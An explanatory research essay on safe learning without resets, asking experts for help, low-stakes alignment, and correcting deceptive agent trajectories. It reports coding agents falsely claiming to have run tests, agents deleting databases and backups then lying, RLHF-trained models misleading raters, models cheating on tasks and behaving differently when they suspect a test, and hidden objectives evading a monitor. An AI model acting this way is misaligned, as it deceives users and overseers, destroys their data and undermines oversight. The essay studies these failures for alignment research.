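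A student that learns to respect a user's edits may still mishandle a variable such as HOME. Cohen and colleagues argue that for many environments, no simulation is accurate enough. The remaining option is to learn during deployment, without resets.

### Why a learner has to ask before it acts

Without resets, no algorithm can learn safely by trial and error alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two possible environments. In one, action A earns a point at every step, and action B leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. The learner can find out which environment it is in only by taking an action that might lead to the trap. Kosoy notes that standard algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

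A common definition of regret compares an agent with the best policy on the agent's own states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap looks successful by this measure, because all its remaining options are equally bad. DAgger's regret has the same weakness because it also compares policies on the learner's own states.

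Several theories avoid the problem in Kosoy's example by letting the learner consult an expert before it acts. DAgger's expert can label a run after it is over, which is too late to prevent an action that cannot be undone.

In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and its advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from the result.

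The advisor can be mediocre, as long as it avoids every trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in each state. The agent's total loss relative to the best possible policy then grows as $h^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as only $h^{1/4}$, where $h$ is the effective horizon (roughly how many steps ahead the reward still matters).

However, the constants are enormous. With 1,000 hypotheses, guaranteeing an average loss below 0.1 per step would take an effective horizon of about $10^{22}$ steps, even ignoring several other factors.

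Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose that under one model the demonstrator always makes a backup, and under another it makes a backup 70% of the time and deletes the data 30% of the time. The imitator then makes a backup with probability 0.7, asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.3, and never deletes the data on its own.

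The main assumption is that the true demonstrator is one of the candidate models. Let $w$ be its initial weight, $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. The parameter α sets how unlikely a model can be before the imitator ignores it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

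The expected number of questions in the first $T$ steps therefore grows at most as $T^{2/3}$. The true demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the imitator never causes anything on its own that the demonstrator would never cause.

The guarantee is much weaker for accidents that the demonstrator might cause. Over 1,000 steps, even with the most favorable constants, the bound on the imitator's risk is below 100% only if the demonstrator's risk is below about $10^{-180}$. If a careful engineer accidentally deletes a database once in a million tasks, the theorem gives no useful limit on the risk that an imitator of that engineer will do the same.

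The algorithm does far better than its bound in a small simulation by Cohen and colleagues. A travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. With about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Most steps required no recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those that did. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

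**Asking when a situation is unfamiliar.** In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do and whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. They assume that advice carries over to similar situations, so that reusing the mentor's action from a situation at distance $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the risk, for some constant $L$.

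Even so, they prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks toward zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some tasks, although the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, the learner never asks about at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. A wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 0.001%.

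The impossibility disappears if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give two sufficient conditions for a choice between two actions, and they extend the result to more actions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. It is 1 for a rule with a single cutoff, such as searching only files above a certain length.
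- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. In this case, an adversary may choose every situation.

The algorithm queries the mentor at random times to find out which candidate policies fit the mentor's behavior, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

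If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the added risk of catastrophe over $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. For a million steps, this factor is 0.01 when $n = 1$ and 0.52 when $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, reaching 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ steps. Describing a language model's prefix would probably take far more than ten numbers.

The paper left open whether such a learner could earn a high reward while avoiding disaster. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that it can, under similar assumptions.

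The last column of the table shows the number of questions in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Theory | Guarantee | The expert must | Growth in questions | In a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Average reward approaches the best possible | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | $h^{1/4}$ | 32 |
| Cohen and colleagues | What the demonstrator would never cause stays very unlikely | Be one of the candidate models | At most $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
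| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's | Have a learnable policy that carries over to similar situations | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | 100,000 for $n=1$; 720,000 for $n=10$ |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Average reward also approaches the mentor's | Meet the same conditions | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | 32,000 for $n=1$; 530,000 for $n=10$ |

These theories don't yet give a language model a practical rule for when to ask. The algorithms from Kosoy and from Cohen and colleagues keep track of explicit hypotheses, and a large network has too many possible settings to track each one. Plaut and colleagues' approach requires a measure of similarity that reflects danger. The two `rm` commands above differ by one space, so a measure based on the text would treat the fatal one as familiar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable representation has to place such cases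 far apart and may be hard to build.

### When no single decision matters much

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes the opposite approach and asks what would be left to solve if mistakes were never catastrophic. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then train on whatever situations arise. When the situations change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining fixes it before the harm adds up.

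Let ρ be the largest difference in expected utility that one output can make if the system behaves as intended from then on. This is nearly the definition of μ, with an aligned model as the expert. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a mistake. The goal is to stay within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of an aligned model's total utility over $T$ decisions. The argument is close to the proof of the performance difference lemma.

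Suppose a coding service handles a million tasks worth 1 point each and retrains after every 100. If no decision can lose more than 1 point, then $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is 100,000 points, or 10% of the total value. At 100 million tasks, that share falls to 1%. But if one decision can destroy a database worth 1,000 points, then $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ for a million tasks is 100 million points, a hundred times the value of all the work.

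Christiano's low-stakes assumption requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources before people can retrain them. He doesn't claim that real deployments meet this requirement, and many of the worst scenarios violate it. He treats catastrophes as a separate problem and wants to solve the easier, low-stakes problem first. For a coding agent, edits under version control are nearly low-stakes, and so are deletions if there are backups the agent can't reach. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

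The argument has gaps even when the stakes are low. The regret bound, like DAgger's, assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano replies that poor optimization would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. But a system could do well by that comparison and still do worse than the people it replaces.

The argument also assumes that the training signal reflects the true value of each decision, though some consequences take years to appear. Christiano himself warns that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. Each decision could then do a little harm that nobody recognizes, and retraining would not correct it because the labels would not reflect it.

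## What label can correct a deceptive trajectory?

Our coding agent can also report passing tests that it never ran. The false report doesn't affect its reward, so cost labels such as AggreVaTe's would not penalize it. A correction label could still help, because it specifies the right action even when a wrong one would earn the same reward. This works only if a right action exists, the labeler can tell that the agent needs correcting, and training includes the situations where the agent would lie.

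### Admitting the false report

Just before the false report, the right action is to run the tests or, if the agent has no turns left, to write that it hasn't run them. Once the agent has made the report, the right action is to admit that it was false, and a competent teacher can supply that label as long as the agent has another turn.

Suppose a user who relies on a false report loses 1 point, and the reward includes this loss. If 2% of users rely on the report before the agent's next turn, and the teacher would use that turn to admit the truth, the lie lowers the expected reward by 0.02. But a report often ends the run, so the teacher has no turn to correct it. If every user then relies on the report, the lie lowers the expected reward by the full point. A developer can lower μ in this case by adding a turn, for instance by asking the agent whether its report was true.

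Models don't always answer that question honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, mention a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database and then lied about it when the user asked. To make such answers more honest, they developed self-report fine-tuning. They built 770 short conversations from 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the two answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model also learned to give the wrong answers it was learning to admit.

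The test tasks had little in common with these conversations. The tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns, and the model had secret instructions as well as the user's request. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors, but its secret instructions told it to use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this confidential.

When the researchers asked afterward about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having one, while the trained model almost always did. The F1 score, which is 1 if a model admits every hidden objective and never invents one, rose from 0 to 0.98. When asked further questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

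This is weaker evidence about our coding agent than it may seem. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the model had been given a secret objective, whether or not the model achieved it. The score therefore measures how well a model admits what it was told to do, but our agent has to admit something it did. Li and colleagues also warn that a goal written in the prompt may be easier to extract than one learned in training, and that a model can't confess a goal it can't put into words.

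Confessing meant breaking an instruction, so part of the effect may be disobedience. When system instructions conflicted with a user's, the original model followed the system instructions 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Li and colleagues think this drop in compliance probably contributed to the admissions but was not the main cause.

After the training, the model also achieved its secret objectives and evaded an automated monitor about as often as before. This is expected when labels come only after the mistake. To prevent the lie, a developer also needs labels in the state just before it.

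### Runs that look the same to a rater

The agent's list of commands shows that it never ran the tests, but a rater who reads only the final report can't see this. Here the student knows more than the labeler, the reverse of the situation with the privileged teachers discussed earlier.

Suppose 95 of every 100 reports of passing tests are true. A labeler who sees only the reports has to give all 100 the same label, and the label with the fewest errors is to leave the report alone. A student that copies these labels perfectly has zero training loss but never admits to any of the five false reports.

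Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what happens when such raters give preference labels. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, and $o(s)$ the part of it that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the policy to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and two runs that look the same to the raters always get the same score.

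Suppose our agent's patch passes the tests 70% of the time. Reporting without proof that the tests passed is worth 1 point to the user if they did, and −1 if they failed or never ran. Admitting that they failed or never ran is worth 0. The agent can also attach the test log as proof, but the user then has to read it, so a true report is worth only 0.7. The best policy is to run the tests and report the result without a log, which is worth 0.7 on average.

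The rater can't check a bare report. If the rater assumes that 90% of them are true, each one looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even when it is false. The next table shows which policy looks best at three levels of trust.

| Bare reports the rater assumes are true | How much one looks worth | Policy that looks best | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | Report a pass without running the tests | −1 |
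| 70% | 0.4 | Attach the log if the tests pass, and report a pass anyway if they fail | 0.19 |
| 40% | −0.2 | Attach the log if the tests pass, and admit it if they fail | 0.49 |

At 90% trust, the agent has no incentive to run the tests first because doing so would earn the same score. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy scores higher because raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs at 40% trust, where the agent gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. At 70%, the policy does both. Neither definition refers to the model's intentions.

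Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem assumes that a given state always looks the same to the rater and that raters don't know which policy produced the run. A rater who knew the policy exactly could judge it correctly without seeing anything, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

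A small simulation tested the theory on an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted.

A developer who knows what raters can see might try to correct for it, but the labels may not contain enough information. At 90% trust, the raters' choices reveal only that

$$0.9 \times (\text{value of a true report}) + 0.1 \times (\text{value of a false report}) = 0.8$$

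Values of 1 and −1 fit this equation, but so do 0 and 8. Further comparisons between bare reports and admissions cannot rule out the second pair, and an algorithm that chose it would train the agent to lie. Correcting for the raters' limited view produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF produced it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the raters' choices did not determine the answer.

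Evidence from human evaluators also suggests that approval can be too low as well as too high, much as in the theory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models on question-answering and programming tasks. RLHF with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. A perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every unit test, raised correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, this reward gave the model no incentive to explain its answers well, so its explanations often left evaluators unsure.

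*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a more recent case, though only an anecdote, in which the evaluator could see everything. Peralice, a LessWrong user, skimmed runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. In fact, the model had misstated numbers in its own code, in a way that changed what the solution did. The code was available all along, but peralice had read too quickly to catch this.

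### Prompts that look like tests

Even if labelers see everything and every label is right, DAgger's guarantee doesn't extend to kinds of prompts missing from training.

Divide prompts into those that look like a test to the model and those that look like real use. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the share of runs on test-like prompts in which the student does something the teacher would not do, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the same share for real-looking prompts. If a fraction $p$ of training prompts and a fraction $r$ of deployment prompts look real, then

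$$\epsilon_{\text{train}} = (1-p)\,\epsilon_T + p\,\epsilon_R \qquad\qquad \epsilon_{\text{deploy}} = (1-r)\,\epsilon_T + r\,\epsilon_R$$

If no training prompt looks real, $p$ is zero and $\epsilon_R$ drops out of the first equation. A student could then have zero training loss by copying the teacher perfectly on test-like prompts, even if it claims to have passed tests it never ran on all prompts that look real. If all deployment prompts look real, its error rate in deployment would be 100%.

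More rollouts on the same prompts would not expose this student, just as they could not reach the rare state in Foster and colleagues' counterexample.

If $p$ is above zero but smaller than $r$, the training error does limit the deployment error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{deploy}} \le \frac{r}{p}\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}$$

For $p$ = 1% and $r$ = 100%, a training error of 0.1% allows an error of up to 10% in deployment.

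The value of $p$ depends on how prompts look to the model. Counting prompts by source doesn't give $p$, because a developer may train on genuine user requests that the model takes for tests.

The equations show that such a student is possible, not that training will produce one. A student that behaves the same way on both kinds of prompt also has zero training loss, and it may be simpler to learn. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave differently on the two kinds of prompt.

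Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more specific figure from the model's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much behavior changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's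 *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

peralice measured a change in behavior directly, using Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

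If all of a developer's test prompts had a similar effect to that sentence, the tests would understate the cheating rate elsewhere by a factor of about five. But this was one sentence in one environment, and peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. The 34% also isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the environment was itself an obvious trap.

### Checking more of what the agent did

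The most direct remedy for raters who see too little is to show them more. The command log shows whether our coding agent ran the tests, and a simple program could compare the log with the agent's report. Where such a record exists and the agent can't alter it, raters can tell the two runs apart, and the problem that Lang and colleagues describe no longer arises for lies about running the tests.

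Full checks cost more, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining some of them with cheaper ratings based on partial information. The earlier example shows how many checks this might take. At 90% trust, an unchecked false report earns 0.8, and an admission earns 0. Suppose the developer checks a random fraction $c$ of runs and gives a penalty $P$ for each false report found. Lying then earns an average of

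$$0.8\,(1-c) - P\,c$$

If the penalty is 1 point, equal to the harm the lie does, the developer has to check more than 44% of runs before admitting the truth earns more reward on average than lying. If the developer checks only 10% of runs, the penalty has to exceed 7.2 points. A reward model that reads the whole log could need fewer checks, because it could apply what it learned from the checked runs to the others.

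When logs can't show whether a model lied, a labeler needs another source of information. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model itself, although that helps only if it answers honestly. Li and colleagues tried a version of this with a different model from the one that had done the task, giving the self-report model transcripts of runs by the original GPT-4.1 and asking it about hidden objectives. It detected them slightly less often than in its own runs and recovered fewer of the details, but still did far better than the original model. A misleading cover story in the prompt reduced what it revealed on all four tasks, whereas the cover story had made little difference on three of them when the model reported on its own runs.

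A developer can also look for hidden behavior in the model as a whole. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behavior in plain language. The adapter detected all seven behaviors they tested. For some of these, the closest earlier method consistently reported the wrong behavior. The new adapter still made about half as many false reports as that method, so a labeler couldn't assume that every description was correct.

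Such a description could tell a labeler where to look, for example if a model gives false answers only on one topic. It would not show whether the agent ran the tests in a particular trajectory. The method also needs access to the model's weights and fine-tuning data, which the developer has but an outside rater usually doesn't. Kutsyk and Zieliński chose and implanted the seven behaviors, so the result may not carry over to behavior that arises by accident.

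The evidence for giving labelers more access is good when they can answer the question from a reliable record, but more limited when they have to depend on a model's own account.

### Honesty beyond the training prompts

More access improves the labels but doesn't change which prompts the student sees. A developer can change the prompts by training on a wider range of situations, including more that look real to the model. Raising $p$ from 1% to 20% lowers the largest possible ratio of deployment error to training error from 100 to 5. But $p$ can fall as models get better at spotting tests, even if the prompts stay the same.

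This remedy rests mainly on the inequality. OpenAI's simulated user, who made conflicting edits during training, exposed a model to a new hazard, but that does not show that the model mistook the situation for real use. One of peralice's other tests suggests that variety matters. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on environments designed as traps, but it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so a developer who had used only the traps would have had too favorable an impression of it.

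No developer can include every situation in the training data, so the model has to generalize to some of them. The self-report experiment is encouraging because training on 770 short conversations about school subjects changed the model's answers after long tasks with tools. Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why.

When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers already in the conversation, without training it to give them, most of the effect disappeared. It partly returned when the prompt told the model to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like the model's own. This resembles DAgger's principle of labeling the learner's own mistakes, but Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. Training on the wrong answers alone reduced the model's accuracy at judging whether it had just told the truth from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give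 50%. Learning to admit errors then required a larger change to the model, which may have carried over to more situations.

The labels also had to match what the model believed. The researchers tested this with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. Training the model on factually correct labels, which taught it to call its confident answer false, mostly failed to make it more honest elsewhere. Much of the gain in honesty returned when the labels followed its mistaken belief instead.

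That creates a difficulty for DAgger, whose expert chooses a label from the state alone. For a language model the state is text, and one student can write a false sentence by mistake while another writes the same sentence knowing it is false. If asked "Was that true?", the first would honestly answer "yes" and the second "no", so a labeler who can't tell what the student believes may teach the wrong lesson with a factually correct label. This matters less for the coding agent, because its own history shows that it didn't run the tests.

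These experiments show that honesty can spread from one kind of task to another, but all four tasks were evaluations, so they don't show that it spreads from situations a model takes for tests to situations it takes for real use. Researchers could investigate this by questioning models after runs with and without a statement that the task is a test, as peralice did to compare rates of cheating. If the admission rate stayed the same, that would be some evidence that honesty doesn't depend on whether the model thinks it's being tested, although the model might also take the runs without the statement for tests.
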